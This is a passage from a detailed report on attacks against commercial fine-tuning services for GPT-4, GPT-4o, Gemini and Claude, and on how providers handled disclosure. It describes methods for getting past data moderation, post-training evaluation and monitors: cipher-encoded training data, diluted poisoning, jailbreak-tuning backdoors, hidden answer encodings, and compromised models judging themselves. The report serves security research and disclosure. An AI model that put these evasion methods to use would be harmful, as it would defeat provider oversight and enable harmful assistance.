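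The researchers made the 340 examples themselves and could have made others. But the University of Illinois's summary said the team had "discovered 340 prompts in OpenAI's developer tool", which sounds like a list of faults that an engineer could work through. Descriptions like this may have encouraged the narrower view of the fix.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts the Cognitive Revolution podcast and had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, told Gleave about a similar experience with an ordinary prompt. GPT-4 had followed his blatant instruction to act as a phishing agent and try to trick a named person into giving up information. He reported this to OpenAI, but the same prompt still worked at the public launch in March 2023 and on several later versions. About a year later, a new version refused it, and Labenz got around the refusal without much difficulty by rewording the request. He published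 the old prompt but kept the reworded one private.

FAR AI had followed this pattern more closely in the board game Go. It had found a way to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by setting up positions that KataGo misjudged. KataGo's developers spent most of a year training it on thousands of such positions, and the original attack largely stopped working. FAR AI then trained its attacking program against the repaired version and found a new variant of the attack that won very reliably. The researchers went on to run nine rounds of repair and attack on their own copy of KataGo. Each new attack took more effort to find, but the copy remained beatable.

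A Go program is very different from a moderation filter, and KataGo's developers were changing the model itself while OpenAI was mostly screening data. FAR AI had a copy of KataGo that it could attack as often as it liked, before and after every repair, so it could tell that the old attack had failed but the weakness remained. Nobody outside OpenAI could test the GPT-4 filter this way. FAR AI later used a different attack on a newer model, GPT-4o, through OpenAI's service. According to *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (2024), the team thought of the attack one morning, and by evening the model was giving detailed answers to virtually any question.

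## Encoded training data in 2024: ninety days' notice and no technical fix

OpenAI's filter for GPT-4 fine-tuning could catch harmful examples only if it could decipher them. FAR AI had already got past it with ordinary data that contained little or no harmful material. In June 2024, Halawi and colleagues at UC Berkeley and MIT reported that an attacker could also upload plainly harmful material if it was encoded. In this attack, which they call covert malicious finetuning, the attacker teaches the model a private code and trains it on harmful examples written in that code, then sends encoded requests and decodes the answers.

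When the team uploaded its harmful examples in plain English, OpenAI's moderation model flagged 99% of them and the service rejected the job, but the encoded examples passed.

The team then sent 520 harmful requests, in plain language and in code, to the altered GPT-4. An unmodified GPT-4 classified each answer as harmful, a refusal, or unclear.

| Model and requests | Harmful | Refusal | Unclear |
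|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4, plain requests | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Altered GPT-4, plain requests | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Altered GPT-4, encoded requests, answers left in code | 4.2% | 4.6% | 91.1% |
| Altered GPT-4, encoded requests, answers decoded | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

The altered model complied with 99.4% of the encoded requests, all but about three. Many of the sample answers in the paper are quite generic, and in one the model just says it has built the requested website. The figure is therefore a better measure of the model's willingness to comply than of how much its answers would help a criminal. But the model had kept much of its ability. After learning the code, it scored 80.5% on a test of 1,172 encoded general-knowledge questions, and slightly less after the harmful training. That was well above Llama 2 70B, then a leading open model.

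### Why none of the four checks worked

Data moderation failed because the encoded text was meaningless to the classifier. According to Halawi and colleagues, OpenAI rejects a file if even one example is flagged. OpenAI's documentation, as Davies and colleagues quoted it in 2025, refers instead to "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", but the encoded file passed whichever rule applied.

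A provider that rejected strange-looking text would probably have stopped the team's main code, but it would also have turned away some honest customers, such as the one with the Kashmiri dataset. The team also had a second code whose text passes for ordinary English. With that code, 95.1% of the decoded answers were harmful, while the unmodified GPT-4 flagged 9% of them in encoded form. This detection rate was higher than for the main code, probably because alarming words were occasionally visible in the encoded text.

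Detecting every harmful example would not have fully solved the problem, because a model that had learned the main code from harmless examples alone still fulfilled 25.8% of encoded requests. Its safety training had only partly carried over to the new code.

The usual remedy is for a provider to mix safety examples into the training data. Halawi and colleagues tested the effect of this by including refusals in their own data. Without the refusals, the altered model fulfilled 7.7% of plain requests, which might have been enough for a provider to notice. With them, it fulfilled none, but still complied with more than 99% of encoded requests. The refusals made the attack harder to detect because they corrected only the behaviour a provider would test.

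Penalizing the model during fine-tuning for drifting from the original might work better, since answers in a private code are very different from the original model's answers. Outsiders can't test this on GPT-4, and the penalty could also hinder harmless training, as it did in Kaczér and colleagues' tests.

The post-training evaluation performed worst. The fine-tuned model refused every plain request, including the three or so that the original GPT-4 had fulfilled, so a provider comparing the two would have concluded that fine-tuning had made the model slightly safer. The evaluator would have had to send encoded requests to detect the damage.

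The filter used at inference had the same problem as the data classifier. GPT-4 flagged 4.2% of the encoded answers as harmful, but that may be little more than noise, because it also flagged 3.8% of the original model's replies to encoded requests, and that model had never learned the code.

The judge could not identify the answer in 91.1% of cases, which it marked "unclear", and a provider could treat that as grounds for suspicion. Davies and colleagues later tested a monitor instructed to look for suspicious exchanges as well as harmful ones, and it blocked most encoded conversations. OpenAI could have used a similar filter in 2024, though it would have needed to measure how many honest customers the filter also blocked.

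The code also has to be private. Halawi and colleagues sent GPT-4 harmful requests in two well-known codes it had learned in its original training, and it fulfilled 1.5% of them in one code and 34% in the other. When the team rewrote the fine-tuned model's harmful answers in those codes, an unmodified GPT-4 flagged over 99% of them. A model that can read a code can also detect harmful text written in it, but fine-tuning had taught the attacker's copy a code that the provider's copy could not read.

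### Asking the altered model to judge itself

Because the fine-tuned model understands the code, the provider could defend against the attack by asking the model whether its own answers are harmful. When Halawi and colleagues tried this with the fine-tuned GPT-4, it flagged 99.2% of its encoded answers. The unmodified GPT-4 had flagged 99.4% of the same answers after they were decoded.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because nearly every answer in the set was harmful. A judge that called everything harmful would have scored 100%. In a second check, on answers from the model that had learned the code only from harmless examples, the two judges agreed 95% of the time. That model refused most harmful requests. If the second set included those refusals, the altered model could tell harmful text from harmless text in the code. But the team describes the set as "harmful generations",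 which may mean the team left the refusals out.

Halawi and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that the defence depends on "extracting trusted useful work from a potentially compromised system". The attacker chose the data that shaped the judge, and could train it to refuse any safety assessment the provider asks for. A judge that called its own harmful answers harmless would be more dangerous, because the provider would be reassured, whereas refusing every assessment would at least look odd.

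*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* tested self-assessment more widely in 2025, on fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. The study covered seven codes and compared the fine-tuned model's judgement with that of a separate commercial model that no attacker had modified. On the five codes that look like gibberish, the fine-tuned model was right at least 99.7% of the time and the outside model was always right. However, both models had instructions to reject encrypted messages, so they only had to notice that the text was gibberish, without understanding it.

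The two codes that pass for ordinary English are a better test of understanding. On those, the fine-tuned model scored 87.4% and 88.5%, while the outside model scored 45.8% and 80.7%. Knowing the code was a real advantage, but the fine-tuned model still labelled more than a tenth of the harmful requests as safe. The training data in these tests was also not chosen to corrupt the model's safety judgments. According to the study, an attacker could choose data that does this. A classifier that measures the model's internal activity, instead of relying on its answers, got better results.

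Halawi and colleagues suggested a classifier of that kind in 2024 but could not build one for GPT-4 without its weights. They also suggested showing some of the training data to a capable model and asking it to work out the code. GPT-4 could not work out either code, even with 25 examples. By late 2025, Egler and colleagues had an auditing agent that could do this. OpenAI had the weights and had been notified, so it could have tested such a classifier on GPT-4. If it did, it seems not to have published the result.

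A newer form of self-report tries to take the choice of whether to confess away from the attacker. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small set of add-on weights, an adapter, that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They started with hundreds of fine-tuned copies of one open model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single adapter across all of them by minimising

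L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)]

M is the original model, Δᵢ is the change that fine-tuning made to copy i, and A is the adapter. x is a question about unusual behaviour, and y is a correct description of what copy i does. Training changes only A. A second round of training then favoured accurate reports over invented ones.

The researchers tested the adapter on nine models that had been attacked with encoded training data, although the adapter's own training had included no codes. Another program condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses about each model's hidden behaviour. With five runs per model, one of the five guesses was right in 26 of 45 runs (57.8%), and the method identified the behaviour of seven of the nine models at least once. The correct guesses described a model that no longer refused harmful requests, but did not mention a code.

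This partly answers the objection, because the provider adds the adapter after the attacker has finished. Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on 56 models trained not to confess their hidden behaviours. An investigating agent using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. So training a model to deny what it does isn't enough to defeat the method, though an attacker who trained specifically against such adapters might do better.

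A method that makes five guesses per model suits an investigator who already has reason to suspect something. A provider screening every job would also need to know how often those guesses include something alarming about an honest customer's model.

### What the ninety days were for

Halawi and colleagues did the work as part of OpenAI's external red-teaming programme, which gave them early access to GPT-4 fine-tuning. They write that they worked closely with OpenAI throughout and gave the company more than 90 days' notice before releasing their results. OpenAI therefore knew of the attack by about the end of March 2024, and presumably knew of the project sooner.

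This is the most orderly of the early disclosures. The notice period met Project Zero's standard for software, and the people who had to respond were already in contact with the researchers who found the flaw. There was still no technical fix, which suggests that notice alone is not enough to produce one.

Unlike Zhan and colleagues in 2023, Halawi and colleagues report neither a mitigation nor a second run of the attack. They write that the attack was "currently *not* possible to launch" because OpenAI let only trusted commercial partners fine-tune GPT-4.

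They also argued that the vulnerability would exist whether or not they reported it, and that early disclosure made companies more likely to deploy future models safely. That is a reasonable argument for a flaw found before general release. The nearest equivalent in ordinary software is a bug in a test version, which the vendor can repair before the product ships and the public is exposed. On this view, OpenAI deserves some credit because its red-teaming programme found the problem before general release.

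But by the same comparison, the more important deadline for a defence was the wider release, when OpenAI would open fine-tuning of a comparable model to everyone. When the 90 days ended with publication, hardly anyone could use the attack.

### Whether restricted access counts as a fix

In June 2024, the public couldn't fine-tune GPT-4, which was capable enough for the attack. That restriction did protect people, partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo, which anyone could fine-tune, was too weak. When Halawi and colleagues tried the attack on it, the model couldn't learn the code properly and scored close to chance on encoded questions.

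Restricting access also keeps the number of customers small, so the provider knows who they are, can hold them to a contract, and could even have staff inspect unusual jobs. An attacker who needs an approved business account has more to lose than one who can open a new account with a credit card. Restricting access may well have been the best measure available for a flaw with no known repair. FAR AI's Adam Gleave had recommended much the same after the earlier GPT-4 tests.

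Still, it's hard to call the limited access to GPT-4 fine-tuning a response to the report, because it had been in place since November 2023, months before the notice period began. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning* describes it as an "experimental access program", which suggests an unfinished product more than a security measure. The request form suggests the same. It asked applicants for details of their intended application "to better tailor the product to your needs", according to a user who quoted it in *Is there any way to get GPT-4o Fine-Tune Access?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The same user wrote that an organisation without fine-tuning experience would not have access to the model.

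Prior experience and a plausible business plan are weak evidence of good intentions. OpenAI may have run further checks on applicants, but those two requirements would filter out beginners more reliably than attackers. The attack presumably worked for anyone with access exactly as it had for the researchers, so "not possible to launch" was true only for the public.

The restriction also made retesting harder. Another group that wanted to verify a fix in July 2024 would have needed OpenAI's permission or an account that qualified for other reasons.

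Most importantly, the protection lasts only as long as the restriction, and nothing in the paper suggests that OpenAI had promised to keep it. OpenAI kept it for less than eight weeks after the paper. On 20 August 2024, it opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o, its recommended successor to GPT-4, to developers on every paid tier.

By then OpenAI had known about the attack for at least four and a half months. In its launch post, *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI gave automated safety evaluations of fine-tuned models and monitoring of their use as examples of its safeguards. Halawi and colleagues had shown that ordinary versions of both fail against encoded data. OpenAI may have built better versions or had other safeguards it chose not to describe, but the post does not mention encoded data.

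The report is unlikely to have got lost. The post's acknowledgements include an Eric Wallace, and one of the Halawi paper's authors has the same name. If they are the same person, someone who had helped develop the attack was also involved in the release.

Halawi and colleagues had suggested "practical limits" on fine-tuning, rather than closing the service, for models far more capable than their open counterparts. A provider could, for example, admit only trusted partners and monitor how they behave. An attacker gains little from breaking a commercial model if an equally good one is free to download and retrain, so the limits should apply where the commercial model is more capable.

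This advice is sensible, and it fits the finding that only the stronger of OpenAI's two models could learn the code. But honest customers would lose access to the models they would most like to customise, and the provider would lose revenue. The provider would also have to keep comparing its models with the best open ones as those improved, and would end up offering fine-tuning on models that could learn codes well. By 2025 researchers could teach private codes to Llama 3.1 70B, and *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* found that the gap between a model's reasoning in plain text and in code shrank as models grew. The advice limits how much an attacker gains over what is freely available, but it doesn't make the fine-tuned model safe.

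### The claim that the hole was closed

About four weeks after the paper was published, the Center for AI Policy, an American group that campaigned for AI legislation, wrote in *Researchers Find a New Covert Technique to ‘Jailbreak’ Language Models* (2024) that "this specific example is likely no longer possible". The group gave no test result to support this, mentioning only that the researchers had informed AI companies before publishing. It thought the general method might still be a threat, because nobody outside the companies knew which mitigations they had adopted.

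It seems to have been a mistake to infer from the notice that the flaw had been repaired, though the inference is natural for someone used to software. The researchers themselves said the attack was impossible because access was restricted, and that restriction lapsed for GPT-4o less than a month after the group's article. The group also urged companies to include safety data in every fine-tuning job and presented this as the researchers' recommendation, but Halawi and colleagues had found that refusals in the training data left the encoded behaviour intact and hid it from a plain-language evaluation.

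The claim could still be right in a narrow sense, since OpenAI may have blocked the exact dataset the team used. No outside group seems to have published a retest, which would need the original data and the original GPT-4.

The evidence about the method is clearer. By February 2025, Davies and colleagues had run the attack with both codes on GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service. Its screening blocked one set of questions, probably because words about explosives were visible in the text, but let the remaining encoded data through. Egler and colleagues got both codes through again later that year.

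## Datasets with little or nothing harmful to find

Attackers can get past data moderation without using a private code. In 2024 FAR AI hid a small number of openly harmful examples in large files of ordinary text, and OpenAI's filter let nearly all of the files through. In 2025 Davies and colleagues got past moderation with training data in which no single example broke OpenAI's rules. A stricter filter might have caught FAR AI's examples but would not have helped against the later attack.

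### A few harmful examples in an ordinary file

In *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on "poisoned" data, which was mostly harmless with a small share of bad examples mixed in. The bad examples were answers to harmful requests, hostile commentary on a politician, or code with a security flaw that appeared only under a specific condition. The team made four versions of each dataset with increasing shares of bad examples, and a fifth with none.

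OpenAI doesn't publish full details of its checks, so Bowen and colleagues inferred them from their own results and FAR AI's earlier ones. They concluded that OpenAI screened the training data for GPT-4 and both GPT-4o models, and also ran a post-training evaluation on the GPT-4o models. They saw no sign of special safeguards on GPT-3.5 Turbo, although OpenAI had promised in 2023 to screen that model's training data. None of the fine-tuning jobs on GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 failed a check, and both models learned a moderate amount of harmful behaviour.

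On the GPT-4o models, OpenAI stopped half the jobs.

| Bad examples | Model | Poisoned jobs stopped | Job with no poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | GPT-4o mini | 4 of 4 | Stopped |
| Harmful answers | GPT-4o | 4 of 4 | Passed |
| Political bias | GPT-4o mini | 4 of 4 | Stopped |
| Political bias | GPT-4o | 0 of 4 | Stopped |
| Flawed code | GPT-4o mini | 0 of 4 | Passed |
| Flawed code | GPT-4o | 0 of 4 | Passed |

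Data moderation accounted for only one of the fifteen refusals. It rejected the most heavily poisoned political file for GPT-4o mini, then accepted the same file for GPT-4o. This is hard to square with Halawi and colleagues' statement that OpenAI rejected a file if it flagged even one example. A threshold fits better, and a little arithmetic explains why a threshold struggles here. Suppose that a share p of the file is harmful, and that the classifier flags a share d of the harmful examples and a share f of the ordinary ones. The share of the whole file that it flags is then

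p·d + (1 − p)·f = f + p·(d − f)

Without the poison, the same file would have a flagged share of f, so the attack raises that share by only p·(d − f), which shrinks as p does. Because f also varies between benign files, a small increase is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Bowen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI kept its threshold loose because a stricter one would have blocked too many honest customers.

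The post-training evaluation avoids this problem because it tests the model's behavior. It stopped all eight models trained on harmful answers, a clear improvement on 2023. It was much less consistent on political bias, and passed every poisoned GPT-4o model even though they had learned a near-maximum bias. Adam Gleave of FAR AI had predicted a failure like this after the earlier GPT-4 tests. The evaluation was mostly right to pass the code models, since only GPT-4o mini learned to write the flawed code to any real extent, and only from the most heavily poisoned file.

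Altogether OpenAI stopped twelve of the 24 poisoned jobs and three of the six clean ones. Six jobs are too few to give a reliable false positive rate. The three clean jobs it stopped may not all have been false positives, because they contained only passages from novels, which FAR AI had already found could weaken GPT-4's refusals. But OpenAI stopped one GPT-4o job of this kind and allowed another, so an honest customer would not have known what to change.

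### Training the model on a jailbreak

The team's next attack, jailbreak-tuning, also got past the evaluation. Its harmful training examples include a jailbreak prompt, which the attacker then adds to later requests. Before fine-tuning, the jailbreaks the team chose got answers to at most 6% of harmful requests. OpenAI blocked the jailbreak examples when the team tried to train on them on their own, but they passed both checks when mixed into ordinary text. GPT-4o then refused as few as 3.6% of harmful requests, according to *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*.

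The jailbreak partly serves as a backdoor. A GPT-4 model trained this way still refused most requests that didn't include it, so an evaluation without the jailbreak would have found little wrong. On GPT-4, where no evaluation prevented the comparison, jailbreak-tuning also cut the refusal rate by 40 to 60 percentage points more than training on the same poisoned data without a jailbreak. The researchers guess that this is because the training repeatedly acts on one weak point in the model's safety training instead of spreading its effect.

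Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned 23 open models, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters (weights), to see whether size made a difference. They fitted

S = α + β·log N

where S is how far the model's harmfulness score rose during fine-tuning, N is the number of parameters, and α allows for differences between model families and amounts of poison. For harmful answers, β was 0.063 with a standard error of 0.020, so larger models generally learned more harm from the same file. One family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend. If the general pattern holds for commercial models, a filter threshold that was adequate for one model may be too loose for its larger successor.

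### Google, Anthropic and a newer OpenAI model

In February 2025, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso et al., 2025) reported that jailbreak-tuning also worked on models from Google and Anthropic. The full study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen et al., 2025), came out that July and covered five OpenAI models (including GPT-4.1), three of Google's Gemini models, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which customers could fine-tune through Amazon Bedrock.

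Google's Vertex AI had no data moderation, so the team could have trained Google's models on harmful examples alone. Amazon's filter was in some ways stricter than OpenAI's. It rejected the ordinary text the team had used to dilute its OpenAI files, and it blocked the harmful examples when they came without a jailbreak. It accepted the jailbreak versions once the team switched to a different harmless filler.

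The researchers scored each model's answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (specific and convincing). The most effective kind of jailbreak-tuning scored close to 1 on every model in the main comparison. Several strong jailbreaks used without fine-tuning scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the others. The scoring doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so a score near 1 is stronger evidence that a model is willing to help than that its answer is dangerous. But three of the four OpenAI models tested on general knowledge did about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before, so the attack probably left most of their abilities intact.

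Because Google had no filter, Murphy and colleagues could measure how much a filter would have helped by forcing an attacker to dilute the harmful data. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the diluted file scored about 50 percentage points lower than a wholly harmful one. On the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was only 10 to 20 points. A filter that only forced dilution would therefore have protected the older model quite well and the newer one rather poorly. They suggest setting a filter's sensitivity according to how easily each model learns harmful behaviour.

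The attacks that Qi's and Pelrine's teams published in 2023 no longer worked on the current services, according to Murphy and colleagues. But jailbreak-tuning still worked on GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025, more than five months after FAR AI announced the GPT-4o result. Removing GPT-4.1's refusals took ten minutes of engineering and less than an hour in total.

### What FAR AI told the providers

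FAR AI announced its attack on GPT-4o on 30 October 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI opened fine-tuning of that model to the public. OpenAI therefore had at most about ten weeks' notice, and it is unclear whether it had any. Bowen and colleagues instead describe a delay after publication. They withheld the exact prompts and datasets, promised to release prompt templates on 1 December, and invited companies and researchers to write to them for details in the meantime.

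OpenAI had about a month in which the public knew of the method but not the prompts. The researchers accepted that a skilled attacker could probably work out the rest, but thought this would do little extra harm because such a person could already retrain a strong open model such as Llama 3.1 405B.

Murphy and colleagues write that before publishing the 2025 study they "coordinated with some affected companies" to allow time for new safeguards. They don't say which companies, when, or what the companies replied. Their February report had already made the main result public, so by July a private warning could have added only details.

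Claude 3 Haiku also raises the question of whom to notify. Anthropic made the model, but Amazon ran the fine-tuning service and presumably controlled the filter on uploaded data. A report to Anthropic alone might not have reached the people who could change that filter.

FAR AI has been more specific about its other disclosures. Its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) describes how the group got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards and how OpenAI mitigated the flaw before release. It also reports that after FAR AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade people of harmful views, newer versions did so much less. It reports no fix for jailbreak-tuning, only that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were still vulnerable. Since these companies acted on some of FAR AI's reports, they may have found the fine-tuning problem harder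 to fix or cared less about it.

With the July paper, the team released a public toolkit of attack datasets so that companies could test their own services. The toolkit makes retesting much easier, but a provider could also block those exact files, which would improve its results on the toolkit without stopping the attack method.

### Why judging examples one at a time can fail

FAR AI's files contained harmful examples, so a better classifier with a lower threshold could have found them, though it would also have wrongly flagged some honest customers' data. Davies and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied what happens when a dataset contains no harmful examples. They call a defence "pointwise" if it judges each training example, or each exchange with the fine-tuned model, separately.

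The argument depends on two assumptions, both of which seem realistic. The first is that providers allow some requests that contain harmful text. OpenAI's published rules, for instance, let its models translate, summarise or classify such text, and it may also appear in an unrelated task. The second is that a model can answer a request in several equally natural ways, and that the same few ways recur across many requests.

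Suppose an attacker puts a harmful question inside a request that the provider allows. The original model might give any of several innocent answers, and the attacker fills the training data with the ones that secretly stand for the correct reply to the harmful question. Because the original model could well have given the same answers, an honest customer might submit the same examples, and a filter that rejects them must reject the honest customer's too. After training, the model has learned what the answers stand for, and its conversations look as innocent as the training data.

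Davies and colleagues count a visible answer as unsuspicious if the original model would give it with high enough probability. In the attacker's data, the choice among natural answers depends on the correct reply to the hidden question, whereas in honest data the two are unrelated. This dependence is a pattern across many examples and can't be found in any single request and its answer. A choice among k answers can carry log₂ k bits of information, so four innocent answers are enough to encode the reply to a four-option question.

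Halawi and colleagues had expected attackers and defenders to keep overtaking each other as filters and codes improved. Davies and colleagues argue that pointwise filters alone cannot stop this attack. Unlike the data used in this attack, encoded text looks odd, so a filter can learn to flag it.

The weakest assumption is that an honest customer might submit the data. One request to classify a question about explosives is unremarkable, but a file with hundreds of them stands out, and a provider could ban harmful text from training data. Davies and colleagues therefore also trained models only on harmless general-knowledge questions, and the models still applied what they had learned to harmful ones. In one version of this test, every training example was harmless and natural, while in the other, some answers were plainly wrong, which a careful filter might notice.

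### The experiment on OpenAI's service

Davies and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's public service. They tested the models on held-out multiple-choice questions, 61 about improvised explosives and 39 about stealing copyrighted material. For comparison, they ran the two encoded-data attacks from Halawi and colleagues.

OpenAI's screening let the new attacks through, so the team built a stronger defence. It set up two monitors using another OpenAI model, o1-mini. One looked for exchanges that broke OpenAI's rules, and the other looked for exchanges that seemed suspicious. The table shows the share of questions GPT-4o answered correctly without either monitor stopping the exchange.

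| Attack | Explosives, no monitors | Explosives, both monitors | Copyright, no monitors | Copyright, both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text in a permitted task | 98.4% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful text beside an unrelated question | 98.4% | 82.0% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Encoded data, main code | 62.3% | 16.4% | 100% | 28.2% |
| Encoded data, code that resembles English | 90.2% | 34.4% | 94.9% | 23.1% |

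The monitors were quite effective against encoded data but did little against the new attacks. They stopped some exchanges in which the harmful text appeared beside an unrelated question, which lowered that attack's scores to 82.0% and 87.2%. Davies and colleagues attribute those flags to the monitor misapplying its instructions, which allowed such exchanges.

The near-perfect scores are less alarming than they look because the team kept only questions on which several leading models, including GPT-4o, gave the same answer once refusals were set aside. GPT-4o could therefore already answer nearly all the questions. The experiment tested whether it could convey those answers without detection, and it clearly could. But choosing one of four options is very different from writing instructions. Davies and colleagues sketch a way to extend the attack to free text, but they did not test it, and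 it might make the answers worse.

Their paper describes the attack as less practical than other attacks and unlikely to increase risk in the short term. It is unclear whether they told OpenAI before publishing, or what OpenAI could have done with 90 days' notice. OpenAI could have blocked the particular wordings they used, but their argument applies to any set of natural answers. Li and colleagues say that researchers have since reported further attacks that use only harmless-looking data.

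### What the argument leaves open

The argument applies only to defences that examine one item at a time. A provider that examined the whole file might notice that certain answers appeared with certain hidden replies far more often than expected by chance. But to test for this directly, it would have to guess what the answers stood for, and a large dataset contains many meaningless patterns.

The attacker can also make the pattern less obvious. Davies and colleagues let each reply correspond to as many as nine different answers instead of one, and GPT-4o mini still learned the scheme with little loss of accuracy. Each answer would then appear only a few times in a random sample of the file. They suggest padding the file with unrelated examples would help the attacker further. They looked at this only briefly and did not test it against a real whole-dataset detector, like those other researchers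 built later in 2025.

A monitor that reads the finished model's exchanges one at a time fails for the same reason as the data filter. A monitor that followed an account over weeks might notice a customer who kept sending permitted requests that contained questions about explosives. Some honest customers, such as a company that moderates an online forum, would look much the same, so a provider might have to ask who the customer was and what the model was for.

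### Whether raising the cost is enough

A provider could accept all this and reply that a defence only has to make misuse more trouble than it is worth, not stop every attack. FAR AI's results strongly support this reply. Murphy and colleagues write in their February report that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks they describe, and that developers "barely seem to be even trying" to defend models that customers can fine-tune.

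With such a filter in place, an attacker would have to hide the answers, perhaps in a code. Monitors like those of Davies and colleagues would then stop about two thirds to three quarters of the encoded exchanges. The remaining attack would take more planning and, so far, answers one multiple-choice question at a time. Someone who wants help with a fraud and has an hour to spare would probably give up well before getting it to work.

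The reply is weaker where a single success could do enormous damage, as with biological weapons. A well-funded group may accept almost any extra work or expense that a filter imposes, and Murphy and colleagues know of no method that guarantees safety against more sophisticated attacks. Attacks can also become easier quickly, since later attackers can copy a published method instead of inventing their own. Stricter monitoring also burdens honest customers, and nobody outside the companies can measure well how much. None of these objections justifies leaving out a basic filter on answers, since FAR AI's altered models were still answering in plain English in early 2025.

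## The 2025 report that earned a bug bounty

Most teams that attacked fine-tuning services left little public record of what they told the provider, or when. The clearest exception is Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), who give dates in *No, of course I can!*. The researchers, from Stanford, the University of Toronto, FAR AI and ServiceNow, first told OpenAI about a new attack on 17 January 2025 and formally submitted it as a security bug on 23 January. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and awarded a bug bounty on 21 February, after which the team published.

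The attack uses harmless-looking training data to teach a model to refuse a request and then answer it anyway. It raised GPT-4o's attack success rate on 300 harmful requests from 8.6% to 57%. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which the team fine-tuned through Amazon, the rate rose from 1.3% to 72%. A GPT-4o judge decided which answers were harmful, and the researchers checked several hundred by hand to make sure people reached similar totals. These figures count every answer the judge flagged, so they aren't directly comparable with Qi and colleagues' 2023 rates, which counted only the worst answers.

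OpenAI's public moderation classifier barely distinguished the attack's training data from ordinary data. It flagged 10.2% of the training examples and 9.8% of the ordinary dataset the team had started from. A provider that set its threshold low enough to reject the attack would have rejected the ordinary dataset too, or come very close.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed

Kazdan and colleagues include a short statement about each company that the company endorsed. OpenAI's fine-tuning team "confirmed their understanding of the vulnerability and gave us permission to publish", and the statement about Anthropic is nearly identical. Neither statement mentions a fix, a planned fix or a decision not to make one.

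The bounty shows only that OpenAI accepted the report as valid. Software vendors have usually patched a bug by the time they pay for it and clear the finder to publish, but it is risky to assume that OpenAI did. It may have quietly changed something. It may also have seen no repair worth waiting for, or thought that publication would add little risk because FAR AI had already announced an effective attack on GPT-4o. Any fix was at best incomplete, since another group later reproduced the attack on GPT-4.1, a newer model.

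A partial fix should have been fairly easy. The training examples in this attack are harmless but odd, unlike the natural-looking ones that Davies and colleagues used. Honest customers rarely want a model that refuses a request and then fulfils it, so a provider that knew about the pattern could have looked for it in uploaded files. An attacker could respond by rewording the refusals, but OpenAI would at least have blocked the published version and its closest copies.

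The paper gives no dates for the report to Anthropic and doesn't mention a bounty for it. It also doesn't mention any notice to Amazon, which ran the fine-tuning service. The researchers hoped that publishing would warn other providers, so a company such as Google may have learned of the attack from the paper.

### What the comparison suggests about earlier fixes

The paper also compares the new attack with older ones on GPT-4o, so it partly retests flaws that others had reported since 2023.

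| Training data for GPT-4o | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8.6% |
| Openly harmful examples | Blocked |
| Obedient persona | 1.3% |
| Answers that open by agreeing to help | 6.0% |
| Ordinary data | 4.3% |
| The new attack | 57% |

The paper's text states that the team did not test other attacks on commercial models because fine-tuning was expensive, but its GPT-4o results table includes results for them. The text may be left over from an earlier draft. Until someone clears this up, the older attacks' results deserve less weight than the result for the new one.

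If the results are right, OpenAI's filter was still stopping openly harmful files in early 2025, which fits what FAR AI had found since 2023. The persona result is harder to interpret, because a version of that attack had raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to as much as 87.3% in 2023. After the attack on GPT-4o, the model complied with about four of the 300 requests, down from about 26 before fine-tuning.

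Kazdan and colleagues guess that OpenAI moderated fine-tuned models more strictly than its standard ones. The main evidence is that the older methods scored below the baseline. An attack that simply failed should leave the score near the baseline, and a drop from 26 requests to four is too large to be chance. The drop to 6.0% for answers that open by agreeing could well be chance. One of the paper's sample answers from the altered GPT-4o also breaks off after the refusal with the words "Content moderated". Those words may come from a filter, but they could also be the model's own or the researchers' edit.

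However, a strict filter on answers should also have hindered the new attack, which still succeeded 57% of the time. The attack might have evaded such a filter because its answers begin with a refusal, which can fool a classifier. But FAR AI's altered versions of GPT-4o were answering in plain English at around this time, which a strict filter should have prevented.

The training settings differed too. The damage from the 2023 persona attack depended heavily on the number of passes over the data. Kazdan and colleagues rebuilt the attack from a different dataset and made a single pass over 1,000 examples, with a newer and probably more resistant model. A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the failure, since the older attacks stopped improving at around 1,000 examples on an open model. But a single pass may have been too little training for GPT-4o, which could explain why the persona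 attack failed, though not why the model became safer than before.

Alternatively, OpenAI may have mixed safety examples into its customers' training data. This would strengthen refusals in models trained on ordinary or persona data and could make them less harmful than the baseline, but it would do little against an attack that leaves the refusal in place and adds an answer after it. The paper doesn't confirm this, and training on ordinary data might also have made the answers vaguer, so that the judge flagged fewer of them. The safest conclusion is that GPT-4o resisted one rebuilt version of the 2023 attack under one set of conditions. The results don't show which change was responsible or whether the persona method would still fail with more training.

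### Letting the original model start the answer

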